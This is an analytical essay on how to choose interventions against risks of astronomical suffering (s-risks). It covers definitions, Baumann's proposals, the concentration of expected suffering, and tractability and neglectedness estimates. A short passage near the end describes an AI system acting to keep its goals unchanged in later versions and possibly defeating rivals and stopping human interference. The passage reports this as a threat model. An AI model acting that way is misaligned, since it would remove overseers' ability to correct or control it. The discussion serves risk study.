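# Choosing interventions to reduce risks of astronomical suffering

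## What s-risks are and what has been proposed against them

S-risks, short for "suffering risks" or "risks of astronomical suffering", are risks of future events that would cause suffering on a cosmic scale. The concept belongs to longtermism, the view that people today can and should focus on influencing the long-term future. Proposals for reducing s-risks vary widely and include research on how AI systems bargain, voting reform, rules for outer space and campaigns on behalf of animals. Choosing between them is difficult because the events have no precedent and nobody can run a trial to see whether a measure works.

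Two organisations focus mainly on s-risks. The Center for Reducing Suffering, a think tank that Tobias Baumann and Magnus Vinding founded in 2020, works on ethics, on priorities among ways of reducing suffering, and on how advanced AI or space expansion could lead to the worst outcomes, according to its *About us* page. The Center on Long-Term Risk concentrates on AI. According to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), it mainly studies how to reduce conflict and promote cooperation in interactions involving powerful AI systems, and it also supports other people's work through a fund.

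### What counts as an s-risk

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), David Althaus and Lukas Gloor define s-risks as "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts". By "significant" they mean significant relative to expected future suffering, which is the average of the possible amounts of future suffering, weighted by probability. They count only suffering that someone could influence, so they exclude suffering in parts of the universe that nobody can ever reach.

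Whether an event is an s-risk therefore depends on how much suffering it would add relative to the expected amount that people can still influence. If that amount is 1,000 units, an event that would add 300 units is an s-risk, but one that would add 0.01 units is not, even if 0.01 units exceeds all the suffering that humans and animals have endured on Earth so far.

An older definition sets a fixed threshold. Daniel (2017), in *S-risks*, a talk to effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good with limited means), required severe suffering on a cosmic scale, far exceeding all suffering on Earth so far. Baumann kept nearly the same wording in his 2022 book *Avoiding the Worst*. Rozas (2023), in *Review of the book*, raised two objections. One is that if a universe held enough people whose lives were wonderful except for a few minutes of very mild discomfort, the total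 discomfort would be astronomical, and Rozas thinks Baumann would have to call this a serious s-risk. This objection seems to fail because Baumann's definition, as quoted by Knutsson (2025) in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, covers only severe suffering.

Rozas also finds the fixed bar too restrictive because it excludes the rise of industrial animal farming. This objection is stronger. By 2020, people were killing about 70 billion land animals a year for meat, according to figures DiGiovanni cites in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, and few historical events have caused more suffering. Baumann still accepts this exclusion, and holds that an s-risk would have to exceed present suffering by several orders of magnitude.

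S-risks overlap with existential risks, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as risks that would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Althaus and Gloor give an example of an s-risk that is not an existential risk. In a future with 10³⁵ happy individuals and 10²⁵ unhappy ones, only one in about ten billion would be unhappy. Humanity would keep most of its potential, but the number of victims would still far exceed anything in history.

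### Three ways an s-risk could come about

Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, sorts the possibilities by mechanism.

An *incidental* s-risk arises when suffering is a by-product of something else an agent wants. For example, an advanced AI system might run enormous numbers of detailed simulations of minds to predict what people or rival systems will do. If the simulated minds can feel, many of them may suffer. Factory farming is a smaller-scale example, since consumers want cheap meat and miserable conditions are the cheapest way to produce it.

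An *agential* s-risk involves intentional harm. The obvious motives are sadism, hatred and revenge, but the harm can also be purely strategic. For example, if two powers with very advanced technology went to war, one might threaten to create vast numbers of suffering beings unless the other gave way, and then carry out the threat when the other refused. As Daniel pointed out, competition over resources can produce this kind of result even when every party dislikes suffering.

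A *natural* s-risk arises without the involvement of a powerful agent. If wild animals on many planets suffered from hunger, parasites and predators as they do on Earth, the total suffering could be astronomical. (Baumann would class this as an incidental s-risk if human settlers had brought the animals there.) He considers natural s-risks less worrying than the other kinds because no life has been observed beyond Earth and he sees little reason to expect a new natural source of suffering on that scale.

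Many of these scenarios depend on artificial minds being able to suffer. Daniel held that most contemporary views in the philosophy of mind allow this in principle, while DiGiovanni calls it philosophically controversial. Rejecting the possibility rules out the suffering simulations, but not the wildlife on other planets or the wars between biological beings. Baumann also warns against relying on any one scenario. Medieval scholars could hardly have foreseen the atomic bomb, and the scenarios described so far may be only a small fraction of the real s-risks.

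### Who has reason to care

Much of the interest in s-risks comes from people who hold suffering-focused ethical views. In a general introduction, Knutsson and Vinding describe these views as giving "a foremost priority to the reduction of suffering", usually severe suffering rather than mere discomfort. Strong negative utilitarians hold that only minimising suffering matters. Others grant that happiness has value but give it less weight, or recognise a duty to reduce suffering alongside duties to respect life and autonomy. In 1979, Ohlsson proposed an absolute prohibition on benefiting people whose lives are already acceptable if this means someone else's death, unbearable suffering or degradation.

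Knutsson and Vinding's main argument is that a person in agony urgently needs help, and anyone who could help but does not has failed that person. By contrast, they say, no one is wronged when a person with a trouble-free life goes without some further pleasure, or when a happy person never comes into existence. A standard reply is that this reasoning has absurd implications. Hurka objected in 2010 that negative utilitarianism absurdly implies that we should create nothing rather than a world of billions of ecstatically happy people in which one person has a brief toothache. His example counts against views on which every discomfort matters and no happiness can offset it, but it is a weak objection to views that give priority only to extreme suffering.

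Althaus and Gloor use what they call a normative exchange rate, the amount of happiness that would make up for a given amount of suffering, to show how the weight a person gives to suffering affects practical choices. If the future will contain 100 units of happiness for every unit of suffering, a person who thinks 10 units of happiness outweigh one of suffering will be glad for humanity to survive, while a person who thinks it takes 1,000 will not see survival as an improvement in itself. The two disagree about preventing extinction, but they agree that a future with the same happiness and less suffering would be better.

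Daniel observed that every plausible value system counts suffering as undesirable, other things being equal, and Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence As a Cause or Cure For Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, called the prevention of s-risks a common interest of many value systems. This agreement is the simplest reason why people outside suffering-focused ethics may want to reduce s-risks, but it is a weak reason on its own because there are many other good things one could do. Daniel also argued that preventing s-risks is not necessarily the best thing to do even if they are the worst risks. A risk can be the worst in scope and severity and still be so improbable, or so hard to influence, that effort does more good elsewhere.

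DiGiovanni also argues for prioritizing s-risks on the basis of moral uncertainty. People who are unsure which moral view is right may do well to choose actions that look good on most of them, and moral views agree more about the badness of severe suffering than about what is positively valuable. But some philosophers conclude from the same uncertainty that preventing extinction should come first, because if humanity survives, it can keep reflecting and correct its mistakes. DiGiovanni answers that in futures with s-risks, ordinary human values tend to no longer determine what happens, so survival alone would not preserve the chance to correct mistakes. He also concedes that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than extinction, which limits the value of preventing them for anyone who expects the future to be very good.

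### Baumann's 2021 overview

Baumann (2021), in *How can we reduce s-risks?*, gathered the main proposals into one list. It covers five areas of work.

He begins with **values**, because the values of future decision-makers are arguably the most fundamental influence on how the future goes. He wants people to extend moral concern to all sentient beings, including animals and artificial minds, through work that ranges from welfare reforms to meat grown without slaughter. He also wants people to develop and promote suffering-focused ethics. He writes that whether this is the best approach depends on how far anyone can shift social values, whether values will lock in (stay fixed for a very long time) or keep drifting, and whether the work could wait. He doubts that the campaigns chosen to help animals now are also the best ones for reducing s-risks.

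The longest set of proposals concerns **politics and governance**. Writers on s-risks call political polarisation a risk factor, meaning a condition that makes many s-risks more likely or more severe at once. Baumann mentions voting reform, public service broadcasting, citizens' assemblies and compulsory voting as possible remedies. He also wants societies to keep people with strongly psychopathic, Machiavellian, narcissistic or sadistic traits out of power, and to guard against a permanent global dictatorship. Legal scholars could study how laws against threats and extortion might still hold in radically different circumstances, such as between nations or among AI systems. Diplomats could agree on a framework for space before anyone can settle it.

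Research on **bargaining and escalating conflicts** focuses more narrowly on agential s-risks. It uses game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, to find out how future agents might avoid carrying out threats or fighting wars that leave everyone worse off.

**Worst-case AI safety** aims to prevent the worst failures of AI systems, not necessarily to get everything right. Baumann singles out surrogate goals as particularly promising. Designers would give an AI system an extra goal that nobody cared about beforehand, such as a strong aversion to the destruction of some harmless object. Someone trying to extort concessions from the system could then threaten that object instead of people, and little of value would be lost if they carried out the threat.

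The last approach is **capacity building**, which means putting future compassionate people in a better position to act. Baumann has in mind research, contacts with people in relevant fields and a stable community with healthy norms, and he warns against focusing only on how many people one can convince.

DiGiovanni distinguishes targeted approaches, such as designing AI systems that are less prone to destructive conflict, from broad ones, such as making political institutions more stable. Targeted work may have fewer unintended effects, but broad work may help in a wider range of futures, including ones nobody has imagined.

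### How Baumann selected the proposals

Baumann explains his selection of interventions in one paragraph. He included those that seemed to him "sufficiently promising in terms of importance, tractability, and neglectedness". He left out those that are too difficult to influence or likely to backfire by causing great controversy or backlash, such as trying to stop technological progress altogether. He also recommended seeking common ground with other value systems, so that many of the proposals are worthwhile from several moral perspectives.

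He does not define his three criteria. In the sense that suits this kind of comparison:

- Importance is how much expected suffering people would avert if they solved the problem.
- Tractability is how much of the problem a given proportional increase in resources would solve.
- Neglectedness is how few resources already go to the problem, whatever the motive of those who supply them.

The clause about motive matters for issues like polarisation, which few people work on to reduce s-risks. DiGiovanni notes that many work on it to improve government, however, and their efforts count. Multiplying the three quantities gives an estimate of how much suffering an extra unit of resources would avert.

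Baumann does not give the proposals numerical scores or rank the five areas, and he names only one of the candidates he rejected. He also does not apply the tests as strict cut-offs. He suggests distributing future technology so that no single actor could cause an s-risk, but admits that it is hard to see concrete ways of doing so. He warns that moral circle expansion could backfire, but keeps it on the list on the condition that advocates pursue it prudently. Readers would have to work out for themselves why surrogate goals belong on the list and some other idea does not.

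He writes that the most effective ways to reduce s-risks could be "quite different from the interventions outlined", and he treats this uncertainty as a strong argument for capacity building. His criteria may stay useful longer than his list of interventions, since people can apply them to proposals nobody had thought of in 2021.

There is no standard procedure for choosing interventions to reduce s-risks. One workable order is to estimate importance, tractability and neglectedness first, then check whether the intervention could increase suffering, then whether it would provoke a hostile reaction, and last whether people with other values could support it. The estimates come first because a proposal that could achieve very little even if all went well does not merit a long search for possible harms.

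## Estimating importance: where most of the expected suffering lies

Nobody knows which future will happen, so estimates of importance have to use expected suffering, the average amount of suffering across possible futures, weighted by their probability. An intervention can lower this average by making a bad future less likely or less bad.

The choice of intervention depends in large part on how concentrated expected suffering is. If a few very bad outcomes account for most of it, there is reason to study those outcomes in detail and look for ways to prevent them. If many plausible futures each contribute a similar share, measures that do some good in most of them look better.

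### An example with 100 futures

Suppose there are 100 equally likely futures. Ninety-nine contain 1 unit of suffering each, and the last contains 99 units. Expected suffering is (99 × 1 + 1 × 99) ÷ 100 = 1.98 units, and the worst future accounts for half of it.

Suppose one intervention halves the chance of the worst future, from 1% to 0.5%, and makes an ordinary future slightly more likely instead. In expectation, it averts 0.005 × 98 = 0.49 units of suffering. Another intervention cuts suffering by a tenth in each of the 99 ordinary futures, which averts 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099 units. The first intervention is about five times as good, even though there is a 99.5% probability that it will make no difference.

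The result depends on both the size of the cuts and how concentrated the suffering is. If the first intervention lowered the chance of the worst future by only a tenth, it would avert 0.098 units, almost the same as the second. But if the worst future contained 990 units instead of 99, halving its chance would avert about 4.9 units, or 50 times as much as the second intervention. Anyone choosing between the two therefore needs a view on how much worse the worst futures are than the rest.

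### Baumann's measure of concentration

Baumann, in *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?*, turns this into something one can measure. Rank all possible futures by how much suffering they contain, take the worst 1% or 5% by probability, and work out what fraction of expected suffering falls within that group. He calls the idea that this fraction is very large the "extreme outcome dominance hypothesis", and suggests two possible tests for it:

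- more than 50% of expected suffering lies in the worst 1% of outcomes, or
- more than 80% lies in the worst 5%.

Baumann admits that the cut-offs are arbitrary. He suggests the Gini coefficient as an alternative, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if every future contains the same amount of suffering and approaches 1 if a tiny fraction of futures contains nearly all of it. He would count a value of at least 0.75 as support for the hypothesis. For comparison, he gives estimates of 0.61 to 0.68 for global income.

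The three tests can give different results. The table shows what they give for the example and for three versions of the lognormal distribution, a lopsided curve that arises when many independent factors multiply. The parameter σ (sigma) sets how widely the outcomes vary.

| Distribution of suffering | Share in worst 1% | Share in worst 5% | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baumann's thresholds | more than 50% | more than 80% | at least 0.75 |
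| The 100 futures above | 50% | 52% | 0.49 |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 9% | 26% | 0.52 |
| Lognormal, σ = 2 | 37% | 64% | 0.84 |
| Lognormal, σ = 3 | 75% | 91% | 0.97 |

The 100 futures fail all three tests, although a single future holds half of the suffering. The lognormal distribution with σ = 2 passes the Gini test but fails the other two. Quoting the shares is safer than saying whether worst cases "dominate".

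Baumann prefers to rank states of the world at a particular time, for example when civilisation has settled into a lasting condition, or 100 or 200 years from now. A state of the world includes which values are dominant, how well the main actors cooperate and what their technology can do. Each state is ranked by how much suffering one would expect from it given what people know today. The alternative is to rank futures by the suffering they would actually contain, but those amounts may differ enormously just because nobody knows how large the universe is or whether we live in a simulation, and such differences are little help in choosing what to do.

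### How concentrated future suffering might be

Since there are no data on future suffering, Baumann looks at how other harms are distributed. Research suggests that war casualties follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few huge wars can account for much of the total. Losses from natural disasters also have a heavy tail. But people do not usually focus only on the most extreme cases. They prepare for severe earthquakes but not for one that would kill half the population, and police forces spend much, but not all, of their resources on the worst crimes.

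He then asks whether future suffering is likely to be more concentrated than in these cases, and finds the arguments for this weak. Most futures probably contain very little suffering compared with what is physically possible, which leaves room for far worse ones. But the severity of wars also varies by many orders of magnitude, and he doubts that expected suffering varies by more than about six orders of magnitude between states of the world. Writers on s-risks have described specific mechanisms for extreme outcomes, such as threats, but he thinks it very unlikely that anyone will carry out threats on a large scale. Present-day suffering does not clearly support the idea of greater concentration either. Industrial fishing, insect farming and accidental harm to animals could rival factory farming, which may look like by far the largest source of human-caused suffering.

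Baumann concludes that a significant fraction of resources should go to worst cases and the rest to other outcomes. He suggests modelling outcomes with a lognormal distribution but leaves σ open. His guess about the range allows for expected suffering to be more concentrated in the worst outcomes than this cautious conclusion suggests. If six orders of magnitude covered nearly all outcomes (three standard deviations on either side of the middle, on a logarithmic scale), σ would be about 2.3, and the worst 1% of outcomes would contain about half of all expected suffering.

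DiGiovanni reports the stronger claim that steering from the worst outcomes towards the median future would avert many times more suffering than steering from the median future towards one with no suffering. This claim is false in the example with 100 futures, because turning the worst future into an ordinary one averts 0.98 units and removing all suffering from the ordinary futures averts 0.99. There are two arguments that the real future is different. The first is that later generations will probably deal with familiar problems such as poverty and congenital disease without help from people today, since health and life satisfaction have been improving. The second is that, as far as anyone can tell, the universe now contains little suffering compared with what an advanced civilisation spread across many planets could cause.

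The argument from progress is convincing for human diseases but less so for wild animals, whose suffering people may continue to ignore. The argument from scale does not depend on predicting such progress, but it holds only if the worst futures are likely enough to contribute significantly to expected suffering.

### Why concentration does not justify betting on a few scenarios

In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *On fat-tailed distributions and s-risks*, Vinding argues that even if most expected suffering lies in the worst outcomes, it doesn't follow that we should pick the two or three worst scenarios and work on those. A fat-tailed distribution is one in which extreme values are common enough to make up a large part of the total.

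Such a tail can still be wide. In 2007 the richest 1% of Americans owned 35% of the country's wealth and the next 4% owned another 27%, which is close to the lognormal row with σ = 2. Covering three quarters of all wealth would require going beyond the richest 10%. The clearest implication of figures like these is that the low end adds little to the total. The poorest 60% owned less than 5%, so a tax collector with few staff could ignore them, and people working on s-risks could likewise pay less attention to futures with little suffering.

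The top 1% is also a varied group of over three million Americans who made their money in many different industries. Word frequencies are even more concentrated. In a standard collection of American English texts, just 135 words, or 0.27% of the vocabulary, make up half of the text. But a programme to prevent 135 different sources of suffering would not be narrow in any ordinary sense.

The same holds in the example. Suppose that ten equally likely chains of events could lead to the future with 99 units. Blocking one of them would avert 0.098 units, no more than the modest cut in the ordinary futures would. A measure that made all ten a little less likely could easily avert more.

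Vinding adds that some actions reduce many kinds of suffering at once, such as persuading more people to work on the problem, and that each kind may offer some easy opportunities that nobody has taken. We could also be wrong about which scenarios are worst. He compares a narrow strategy to trying to pick the longest of a hundred tickets using mostly speculative information, where the chosen ticket is probably not the longest. People also tend to be overconfident and to reason as if their favourite hypothesis were certain, so they are likely to focus too narrowly.

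This doesn't prove that a broad strategy is better, and Vinding says only that it may be. A team with a cheap and reliable way to block one bad scenario should not drop it just because the tail contains many others. But justifying a narrow strategy requires evidence that the chosen scenario makes up a large part of the tail, as well as evidence that expected suffering is concentrated there.

### Using risk factors instead of scenarios

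In practice nobody can list the worst 1% of futures. Baumann proposed a way around this in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risk factors for s-risks* (2019), with a concept from disaster prevention. Poor governance does not cause a particular disaster, but it can hamper the response and so increase the damage. He names four risk factors for s-risks:

- Advanced technological capabilities. Humanity can probably cause astronomical suffering only with advanced technology, especially the means to settle space. Baumann does not call technology bad in itself, only a source of higher stakes.
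- Lack of efforts to prevent s-risks. Powerful actors might not see the danger in time, might neglect safety because they are racing against rivals, or might not care about the animals or artificial minds affected.
- Inadequate security and law enforcement. Some people will want to harm others, and it is unclear how anyone would police large numbers of autonomous AI agents. Very strong defences could also be dangerous, because outsiders could no longer deter a regime from causing suffering inside its own territory.
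- Polarisation and divergence of values. Groups with nothing in common find it hard to agree even on cheap ways of avoiding suffering, and their conflicts are more likely to escalate.

Baumann guesses that a world with all four factors would be more than four times as bad as a world with only one, because a society can partly make up for one failing if the rest of it works well. For example, if few people care about suffering but the political system produces fair compromises, even a small minority may get the precautions it asks for when they take few resources. If values are badly polarised, enforcing a few basic rules against deliberate harm and threats may still prevent the worst outcomes. A society with all four factors lacks these safeguards.

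Suppose, for illustration, that each factor doubles expected suffering. One factor raises it from 1 unit to 2, and all four raise it to 16. Removing polarisation then averts 1 unit in a world where it is the only problem, but 8 units in a world with all four. Whenever factors compound, the value of working on one depends on which others are likely to be present. Compounding is also a reason to expect concentration, because multiplying many factors that vary independently produces the lognormal curve. If the factors tend to occur together, as arms races and polarisation might, outcomes will vary even more widely.

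To estimate the importance of voting reform, for example, one can ask how much it would reduce polarisation if it succeeded, and how much worse the future would be with polarisation than without it. One can answer both questions without specifying whether the suffering would come from a war, from simulations or from something nobody has thought of. This suits the situation Vinding describes, in which the tail is wide and its contents are mostly unknown.

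However, answers to the second question are still guesses. Baumann gives no probabilities for the four factors and leaves open how advanced AI would change them. A factor may also affect different s-risks differently. He thinks indifference to other beings makes incidental and natural s-risks worse, but is unsure about agential ones. These estimates can distinguish an intervention that affects several factors from one that barely affects any, but they are too imprecise to show that one intervention is 20% more important than another.

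### Whether s-risks are too improbable to matter

A large amount of possible suffering adds little to expected suffering if its probability is close enough to zero. DiGiovanni gives two general reasons to think s-risks are very improbable: there is no direct evidence of them, and most intelligent agents have reasons to shape the future around goals other than causing suffering. The second reason comes from Brauner and Grosse-Holz's *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018).

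Brauner and Grosse-Holz compare the preferences of future agents with those that people today would have after careful reflection. The two could agree, be unrelated, or be opposed, in which case future agents would value exactly what we consider bad. There are vastly more ways for preferences to be unrelated than to be opposed. For example, an AI system built only to make paperclips would be indifferent to whether anyone flourished. Among humans, kindness seems more common than cruelty, and societies ban hurting some others but do not ban helping them. In a calculation they label "wild guesses", Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume that future agents will spend 40 times as many resources on altruistic aims as on the opposite.

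This is a good argument against expecting a future run by sadists. It has much less force against incidental s-risks, which need only indifference. Brauner and Grosse-Holz themselves warn that side effects could be devastating if future agents do not care about the beings affected, and they note that some of the most discussed s-risks are of this kind. They ask whether preventing human extinction is good overall, which it can be if a large amount of happiness outweighs some suffering. They do not claim that s-risks are too improbable to matter. When estimating how much suffering to expect, the 40 parts spent on altruism do not cancel the one part spent on harm, which could be a great deal in a civilisation spread over many planets.

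DiGiovanni replies that technological progress could make space settlement possible and also give powerful agents more ability to cause suffering, whether or not they want it for its own sake. This supports taking s-risks seriously but does not establish how likely they are. An outcome with a probability of one in a million contributes as much expected suffering as all the ordinary futures together only if it is about a million times as bad as they are. If Baumann is right to doubt that the severity of possible futures varies by more than six orders of magnitude, outcomes much less likely than one in a million can be set aside. But this test should be applied to the combined probability of all the routes to very bad futures, and nobody has good grounds for putting that below one in a million.

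Someone who assumes no upper limit on severity can make any scenario, however far-fetched, look important by supposing it would be bad enough. Importance estimates that depend on this assumption deserve little trust.

### Whether importance depends on one's values

People also disagree about importance because they disagree about what is good. Gloor (2018) distinguishes downside-focused from upside-focused views. A downside-focused view, given the facts, mainly recommends making bad things less likely. An upside-focused view puts great weight on bringing about very good futures with vast numbers of flourishing individuals. Classical utilitarians count happiness and suffering equally, but Gloor classes them as upside-focused because he thinks the future offers more happiness to create than suffering to prevent. If they became convinced that the future would be terrible, they would become downside-focused.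 He roughly estimates that a view becomes downside-focused once it treats preventing extreme suffering as 100 or perhaps 1,000 times as important as creating the best possible happiness.

A view can be downside-focused without giving suffering special weight in every choice. DiGiovanni mentions the Asymmetry, the view that it is bad to create someone whose life contains more suffering than happiness but at best neutral to create someone whose life is good. Its supporters may care a great deal about the happiness of people who already exist, but they see little to gain from filling the galaxy with happy people and much to lose if many of the new lives turn out miserable.

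People on the two sides will disagree about whether a mostly happy future with some terrible suffering is worth having, but they can agree on how much suffering it contains and how much an intervention would avert. For choosing among s-risk interventions, importance measures only the amount averted. In the example with 100 futures, halving the chance of the worst one averts 0.49 units on either view. The two sides disagree about how much those 0.49 units are worth compared with, say, a lower risk of extinction.

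This reply works only when people agree on how to count suffering, and often they do not. They may disagree about whether insects or digital minds can suffer, and about how many mild pains equal one severe one. Brauner and Grosse-Holz modeled what would happen if humanity spread into space much as it is today, along with its farmed and wild animals. The expected value was positive when they weighted each being's welfare by its number of neurons, but negative when they used the square root of that number, which gives small animals more weight. Their model counts happiness as well as suffering, but a change in weights can just as easily reorder a list of s-risk interventions. Anyone who estimates importance should therefore state which beings they count and how much weight each gets, and check whether the ranking holds under other reasonable choices.

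## Estimating tractability and neglectedness

Funding work on a problem can be a poor use of money even if the problem accounts for a large share of expected suffering. The problem may be intractable, meaning that nobody can do much about it, or it may not be neglected, because thousands of people already work on it and have taken the best opportunities.

### The three-factor formula

In a 2016 talk, Owen Cotton-Barratt of Oxford University split the value of a little extra work on a problem into three factors. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* contains almost the same split. (80,000 Hours advises people on how to do good with their careers.) For money, the formula is:

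good done per extra dollar =
(good done ÷ share of the problem solved)
× (share of the problem solved ÷ proportional increase in resources)
× (proportional increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The three lines stand for importance, tractability and neglectedness. The share of the problem solved and the proportional increase in resources each appear at the bottom of one fraction and the top of the next, so both cancel. This leaves good done per extra dollar, which for s-risks means suffering averted per extra dollar.

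Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that splitting the estimate into factors is mathematically trivial, but he does it because each factor is easier to interpret and measure than the whole. Neglectedness simplifies to one divided by the total resources already devoted to the problem, so a problem with a tenth of the resources scores ten times as high.

80,000 Hours measures tractability, which it calls solvability, by the share of the remaining problem that people could expect to solve by doubling the direct effort. It says a doubling might typically reduce the damage by 10% to 100% where progress is easy, but by only another 1% where progress is slow. These shares are expected values, so a 10% chance of solving the whole problem counts the same as solving 10% of it for certain.

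### From a doubling to an extra million

Few donors can double a large field's budget, so they need a rule for smaller sums. The usual assumption is that returns are logarithmic, which means that every doubling of resources solves about the same share of the problem. Going from $1 million to $2 million then achieves as much as going from $1 billion to $2 billion. If a problem has R dollars and a doubling solves a share s of it, an extra x dollars solve

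s × log₂(1 + x/R).

When x equals R, the logarithm is 1 and the formula gives s, as it should.

Cotton-Barratt defends this assumption for areas with many separate problems, some thousands of times harder than others. Suppose that about as many problems cost between $10,000 and $100,000 to solve as cost between $100,000 and $1 million, and so on up the scale. If people solve the easy ones first, each tenfold increase in spending buys about the same number of solutions. The benefits follow the same pattern only if solving harder problems isn't systematically more beneficial and no single solution is worth far more than the next best.

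That last condition may fail for s-risks if a few outcomes contain most of the expected suffering. Cotton-Barratt suggests treating such a case as a single problem of unknown difficulty. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* uses a simple model in which a problem is solved completely once total effort reaches some threshold. If the threshold could lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude, each doubling of total effort has about the same chance of crossing it. Expected returns are then logarithmic, even though the work achieves nothing until it reaches the threshold.

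### A worked example

Suppose problems A and B each account for 100 units of expected suffering. A has $10 million in funding and B has $1 billion. Doubling A's funding would solve 2% of it, while doubling B's would solve 10%.

| | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected suffering | 100 units | 100 units |
| Current resources | $10 million | $1 billion |
| Share solved by a doubling | 2% | 10% |
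| Increase from an extra $1 million | 10% | 0.1% |
| Suffering averted by an extra $1 million | 0.275 units | 0.0144 units |

The last row comes from the logarithmic formula. For A it is 100 × 0.02 × log₂(1.1) = 0.275, and for B it is 100 × 0.10 × log₂(1.001) = 0.0144. The extra million does about 19 times as much good in A because B already has a hundred times as much money, even though A is only a fifth as tractable.

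This advantage shrinks as A attracts funding. Once A has about $200 million, the next million does as much good in either. Cotton-Barratt therefore separates marginal priority (where the next dollar should go) from absolute priority (how much a problem should receive in total). A society free to divide all the money between A and B would give B five times as much, but a donor with $1 million should still choose A given current budgets.

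By 80,000 Hours' standards, A's 19-fold lead over B is a close call. The organization scores each factor so that two points stand for a factor of ten, which makes A's lead 2.6 points. It is reasonably confident in a ranking when two problems differ by at least four points, a factor of 100, and considers a gap of three or less a close call.

### How much tractability can vary

The 2022 essay *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* takes as its baseline a problem with a 10% chance of being solved when resources double. Under logarithmic returns, a problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, to reach the same 10%. Most problems that are solvable in theory are easier than that, according to the essay. Doubling the resources would completely solve a problem ten times more tractable than the baseline,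 but such problems are rare. The tractability of most problems people seriously consider should therefore vary by no more than a factor of 100.

Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, derived a similar result from a model of research. Let z be the resources spent so far, y some much larger amount, and p the probability of success by the time spending reaches y. The simplest version measures tractability as p ÷ ln(y/z), where ln is the natural logarithm. If there is an even chance of success by the time spending has grown a hundredfold, doubling current spending has about a 7.5% chance of solving the problem. If even odds require ten thousand times the current spending, the chance is still 3.8%. An estimate of difficulty can therefore be wrong by a factor of 100 and change the result only by a factor of two.

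Errors in p, the chance of ever succeeding, matter far more. If p is 0.05% rather than 50%, tractability falls a thousandfold. This is the main worry for s-risks, because it is uncertain whether anything people do now will affect suffering in the far future.

### Contingency and persistence

DiGiovanni adopts two conditions from the philosopher William MacAskill. An intervention has to prevent some precondition for s-risks, and this change has to be both *contingent*, meaning that the outcome depends on what people do in the near term, and *persistent*, meaning that the world does not easily revert.

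Suppose a campaign raises the chance of a protective treaty from 40% to 60%, a gain of 20 percentage points. Suppose also that the treaty, once in force, has a 90% chance of surviving each decade, and that nobody adopts it later or revives it. Its chance of lasting a century is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so the campaign raises the chance of protection in a hundred years by 7 points. After 500 years the gain is about 0.1 points, so the campaign does almost nothing to reduce a danger that far ahead, despite its large initial effect.

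Evidence that a bad condition will persist by default makes changing it more important and can also make success less likely. For example, DiGiovanni lists the wish to see wrongdoers suffer among the values that could lead to s-risks. This wish appears throughout history, which suggests that it is not specific to one culture and will probably survive unless people argue against it. That makes it a serious long-term danger. But it may also survive the arguments, or return a few generations after people have given it up.

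### Looking for points of lock-in

The treaty is much more likely to provide permanent protection if the world soon settles into a lasting condition. Suppose this happens in 20 years, and any treaty in force then becomes permanent. The treaty would have an 81% chance of surviving those two decades, so the campaign would raise the chance of permanent protection by about 16 percentage points.

DiGiovanni uses the term *persistent states* for conditions that last a very long time once the world enters them. If the world could soon enter either of two such states, and one is much more prone to s-risks, people can try to steer the world towards the other. They then need to predict events only until the world enters one of the states, which partly answers the worry that nobody can foresee effects in the far future (a problem philosophers call cluelessness).

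Space settlement could be one such point. If settlers leave before humanity has worked out its moral aims, the distances between their civilisations could make it very hard for them to agree later on preventing suffering. Advanced AI could be another, because an AI system that evaluates plans by its current goals has a reason to make sure its later versions keep those goals. DiGiovanni thinks the first system able to defeat its rivals and stop humans from interfering could start a persistent state, and that avoiding goals that would motivate vast suffering may not require foreseeing many later events.

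DiGiovanni concedes two weaknesses in the search for lock-in points. It may be very hard to tell which persistent state is more prone to s-risks. There may also be no single moment when the world enters such a state, because it could drift gradually towards a bad one from many starting points. In that case, the outcome might not depend on anything people do this century.

If lock-in is distant or nobody can prevent it, DiGiovanni sees more promise in shaping social institutions. Another option is to prepare later generations, who will know more about the dangers but have less time to get ready. Preparation such as a research literature or a cooperative norm helps only if someone still uses it when the danger arrives.

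### Whether the worst is easier to avoid than the best is to secure

DiGiovanni suggests that s-risks may be more tractable than other long-term problems because a very good future requires many conditions to hold at once, whereas a massive increase in suffering is one relatively simple condition to prevent. If a very good future needs ten independent conditions, each with an 80% chance, its probability is about 11%. Raising one of those chances to 90% adds just over one percentage point.

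Making an AI system reliably follow its users' intentions may require fundamental changes to how developers build AI. Preventing s-risks may require only part of that, such as steering systems roughly away from the most dangerous preferences. DiGiovanni adds that malevolent humans may be easier to deal with than AI systems, whose behaviour is harder to model. He leaves open whether s-risks are more tractable overall.

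The comparison with an ideal future is sound but limited, because an outcome that is simple to describe can have many causes. Prevention is easy only if those causes share a step that someone can remove. Partial solutions also need to be ones that others would miss. DiGiovanni notes that developers who do not care about s-risks will probably adopt trivial or obvious safeguards anyway.

The argument mainly supports working on s-risks rather than trying to bring about an excellent future. It is less useful for choosing among s-risk interventions, because they all aim to avoid something bad. But it favours measures that only have to rule out one kind of event over those that require a whole society to change in several ways at once.

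### Counting staff and money

DiGiovanni calls s-risks "very neglected" but gives no headcount or budget. One could quantify this by adding up staff and spending at the Center on Long-Term Risk and the Center for Reducing Suffering, grants to outside researchers, and the time people elsewhere spend on the subject. The total needs a date, because one large grant can double a small field's budget within a year.

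80,000 Hours scores neglectedness by annual funding or full-time staff. A problem with $1 million or 10 staff gets 10 points, one with $10 million or 100 staff gets 8, and one with $100 million or 1,000 staff gets 6. If money and staff give different scores, the lower one applies because that is where most of the resources are, so a problem with $10 million and 1,000 staff gets 6. Unless a thorough search shows otherwise, 80,000 Hours assumes that every problem receives at least $1 million, since even obscure ones usually attract someone.

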